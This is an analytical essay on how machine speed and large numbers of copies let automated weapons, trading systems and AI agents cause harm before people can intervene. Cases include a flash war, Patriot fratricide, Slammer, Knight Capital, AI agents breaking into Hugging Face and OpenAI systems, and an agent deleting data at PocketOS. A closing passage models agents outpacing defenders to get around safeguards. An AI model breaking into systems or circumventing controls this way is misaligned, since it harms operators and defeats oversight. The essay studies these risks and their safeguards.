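Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears a "flash war", in which two automated forces escalate a conflict before their commanders can intervene. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, he compares this with the flash crash and points out that battlefields have no equivalent of an exchange's power to halt trading. In a December 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he added that competition could force people out of decisions even if the machines decided badly, because the slower side might lose. He thinks this may take several decades.

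A trading halt imposed from outside may have ended the 2010 flash crash, but nobody could impose a halt on a war fought at machine speed. The same is true of a slow war, because nobody has authority over both armies. In a slow war, though, leaders have time to telephone each other and agree to stop, and machine speed would remove that time.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes adapting the stock market's circuit breakers for military AI. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, reports that Scharre considers them vital. A country could impose one on its own weapons without the enemy's consent, for example by requiring a commander's approval after every ten shots. But it might hesitate to pause while the enemy was still firing.

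Scharre's earlier work gives a more exact account of the danger. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which he wrote in 2016, estimates how much damage a faulty weapon could do before anyone corrected it. This depends on the force of each shot, the rate of fire, the delay before correction, the ammunition and the range. These are close to the terms in the formulas used here for runaway agents, with ammunition and range as the reach R. Scharre applies the idea to weapons that attack radars:

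| Weapon | Time in the air | Who picks the target | Most it can wrongly hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | about 4.5 minutes | a person | one target |
| Harpy loitering munition | over 2.5 hours | the weapon, over a wide area | one target |
| Autonomous drone (hypothetical) | 8 to 24 hours | the weapon, over a wide area | as many targets as it has missiles |

Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons carry a "qualitatively different" risk, partly because one flaw can affect a whole fleet, while thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. His comparison of weapons supports this point, but it also implies that a fast weapon with little freedom can be safer than a slow one with a lot of freedom. The same error in recognising a radar is least dangerous in the HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) and more dangerous in the drone, because the drone has more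 time, room and ammunition.

### The Patriot shootdowns and a wargame

American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing the crews. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this happened. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned in 1992 about the system's automatic mode, in which a Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. The Patriot's engineers had adapted this mode from a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse it than in the crowded sky over Iraq.

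After the first shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby so that staff could check again before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit the F-18 instead.

Two of the system's 11 engagements in that war were against friendly aircraft. Speed contributed indirectly, and large numbers played no part. The Army used the automatic mode because people cannot complete all the steps of intercepting a ballistic missile in time. But a person gave the order that led to the second shootdown, and he misunderstood what it would do. Hawley blames excessive trust and poor training, while *Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to decisions made during software development.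 The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, a remedy that depended on having a superior who could impose it.

A team led by Yuna Huh Wong tested the idea of accidental escalation in a wargame for RAND, an American research institute, and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The players could set how much autonomy their forces had, and they used the settings to show the other side how determined they were. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

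The game shows how this might happen but not how likely it is, because its outcome depends partly on the designers' assumptions about how future weapons would behave. The team calls the report exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. It also found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, which would give armies a reason to keep people involved.

Militaries may also adopt such weapons too slowly for Scharre's scenario to arrive soon. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, predicts that many projects will never reach the field, though it also warns that militaries may adopt some systems too eagerly. According to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), armed forces have come to depend more on information systems over five decades, while their coordination problems have grown and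 their wars have dragged on. That history is evidence against the idea that automation always makes war faster, but it is little evidence about brief exchanges between automated defences, which can happen within a long war.

### The case for ordinary safety engineering

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against treating AI as a new kind of danger. They distinguish advances in AI models from the products companies build with them, and from people's use of those products. These stages move at different speeds, and the last is usually the slowest because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous.

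They also deny that the only options are to have a person approve every step or to trust an AI to behave perfectly. Engineers can monitor a system, restrict its permissions and build in fail-safes, as they do with other dangerous machines.

Evidence from software development supports part of their argument, since coding agents increased the number of finished releases much less than the amount of code. But slow adoption protects the public only from the risks of released products. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had never released. Criminals also don't have to wait for a regulator or redesign a factory, and the NCSC's findings suggest that they adopted attack agents within months.

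The argument from safety engineering has held up better than the argument about adoption. A capital limit would have stopped Knight's router, and narrow permissions held back one of OpenAI's agents. But an organisation may be unwilling to accept the drawbacks of a good safeguard, as OpenAI's reluctance to cut outside connections showed.

CNA (2018), a report from an American military research organisation, found that requiring a person to approve each shot would not remove the danger to civilians, because people also misidentify targets under pressure. Moving some decisions to an earlier stage of planning had worked better in Afghanistan. People who make a decision the day before also do not have to act at the speed of the weapon.

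In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon surpass people. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people do, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when such systems will come. Karnofsky's calculation assumes copies as capable as people, so an argument based on today's agents cannot refute it, nor does it show that today's agents are already a new kind of risk.

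Speed can help defenders too. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, rapid warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to immunity 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would cut it 18-fold. If each patient would otherwise infect ten people, each would then infect about 0.6 on average, and the outbreak would shrink.

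The estimate is rough, but the defence it describes would mostly be in place before an attack, so it would not have to react faster than the attacker. Fixing machines before Slammer arrived would have worked the same way. AI could design better air filters quickly, but people would still have to install them in millions of buildings, while an attacker needs only one release. Until they do, extra speed may help the attacker more.

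### If the agents had been slower or fewer

We can test both sides by asking, for each case, whether people would have stopped the agents if the agents had been ten times slower, and whether the harm would have happened with one agent or program instead of many. All the answers in the table are inferences from published times and counts.

| Case | Ten times slower | One instead of many |
|---|---|---|
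| Slammer | Still too fast to stop | About 250 machines infected in an hour |
| Knight Capital | Same response, but a loss of perhaps $46 million | The same fault, probably with a smaller loss |
| Hugging Face | Probably stopped before the agents controlled several groups of servers | A break-in possible, but much less likely |

The answers for Slammer are the most reliable because the worm's spread followed simple mathematics. At a tenth of its speed, it would still have finished spreading well before administrators blocked it. For a one-hour response to limit it to 10 per cent of the vulnerable machines, it would have had to spread about 32 times more slowly. Even then, people would have had to use the extra time well. Code Red spread far more slowly than Slammer and still infected more machines.

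Copying mattered more than speed in Slammer's spread. If one machine had sent packets at Slammer's early rate of 4,000 a second, but the machines it infected had not attacked others, it would have hit about 250 vulnerable machines in the hour before the filters went up. It would have needed 12 days to try every address once.

Knight's staff did stop their router, so slowing it would have reduced the loss but not changed whether they could stop it. The $46 million estimate assumes they would still have taken 45 minutes. They might have taken longer to notice a smaller position, but it would also have been easier to sell. The fault began on one server, so it did not depend on having many. We don't know how much the other seven added to the loss.

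In the Knight case, staff could have intervened at any moment but did not know which system was at fault. AI and Faith, retelling the case from a book by Scharre, therefore draws the wrong lesson by presenting it as a warning about systems "with no ability for humans to intervene".

Slower agents would probably have made a large difference at Hugging Face. The real agents needed almost 13 hours to gain high-level access to several groups of servers, and the company locked them out after 46 hours. At a tenth of the speed, agents would have done in those 46 hours only what the real ones did in less than five. This assumes that the company would have noticed the slower agents just as soon, even though they would have set off fewer alarms.

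OpenAI might have gained less from extra time. It already had 23 days between the June alert and the final block, and its staff misread the first warnings. The later alarms came from the agents' break-ins, which would also have been delayed. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to work out what the agents were doing.

If OpenAI had launched only one agent in July, an attack would have been very unlikely. At most 3.5 per cent of the agents it launched took part, and many of those joined because others had. A single agent could still have done serious harm if it had found the passwords, but launching many agents made it likely that one of them would find them.

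Neither speed nor the number of agents made much difference at PocketOS. Only one agent was involved, and at a tenth of the speed the deletion would have taken 90 seconds, probably still too short for anyone to notice.

### What else has to go wrong

Speed and numbers do little harm if agents can't access anything that matters. A million agents that could each write only to a private scratch file would do little besides waste electricity. Every accident in these cases required access to a network, a market, a database or a weapon.

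But large numbers of agents can be dangerous even if each has narrow access and nobody intends harm, when copies share something limited, such as buyers or network capacity. Wang and Saxena's simulated agents each held only 300 shares, but hundreds of them crashed the price because they all needed buyers at once. Slammer's packets were small, but there were enough of them to overload networks.

Irreversible actions make speed dangerous even when there is only one system. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge whether they were real. He decided they were not, and he was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket engines, as Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* recounts. The article argues that people need at least a minute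 to make a considered decision. A system that launched in seconds would not have left him that minute, and nobody could have called its missiles back. The same speed would have done little harm if the alarm had only caused aircraft to be moved to another base.

Bad aims matter most when agents look for ways around a safeguard. In the earlier example, defenders closed each route within an hour and agents took 47 hours to find another, so the agents had access about 2 per cent of the time. Agents that searched ten times as fast would have access about 18 per cent of the time, and agents a hundred times as fast, 68 per cent. More agents searching at once could have the same effect. Defenders who close routes one by one would have to speed up as much as the agents to hold the agents' access at 2 per cent. A short list of permitted connections removes the need to keep up, as long as the list is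 right and the agents can't change it.
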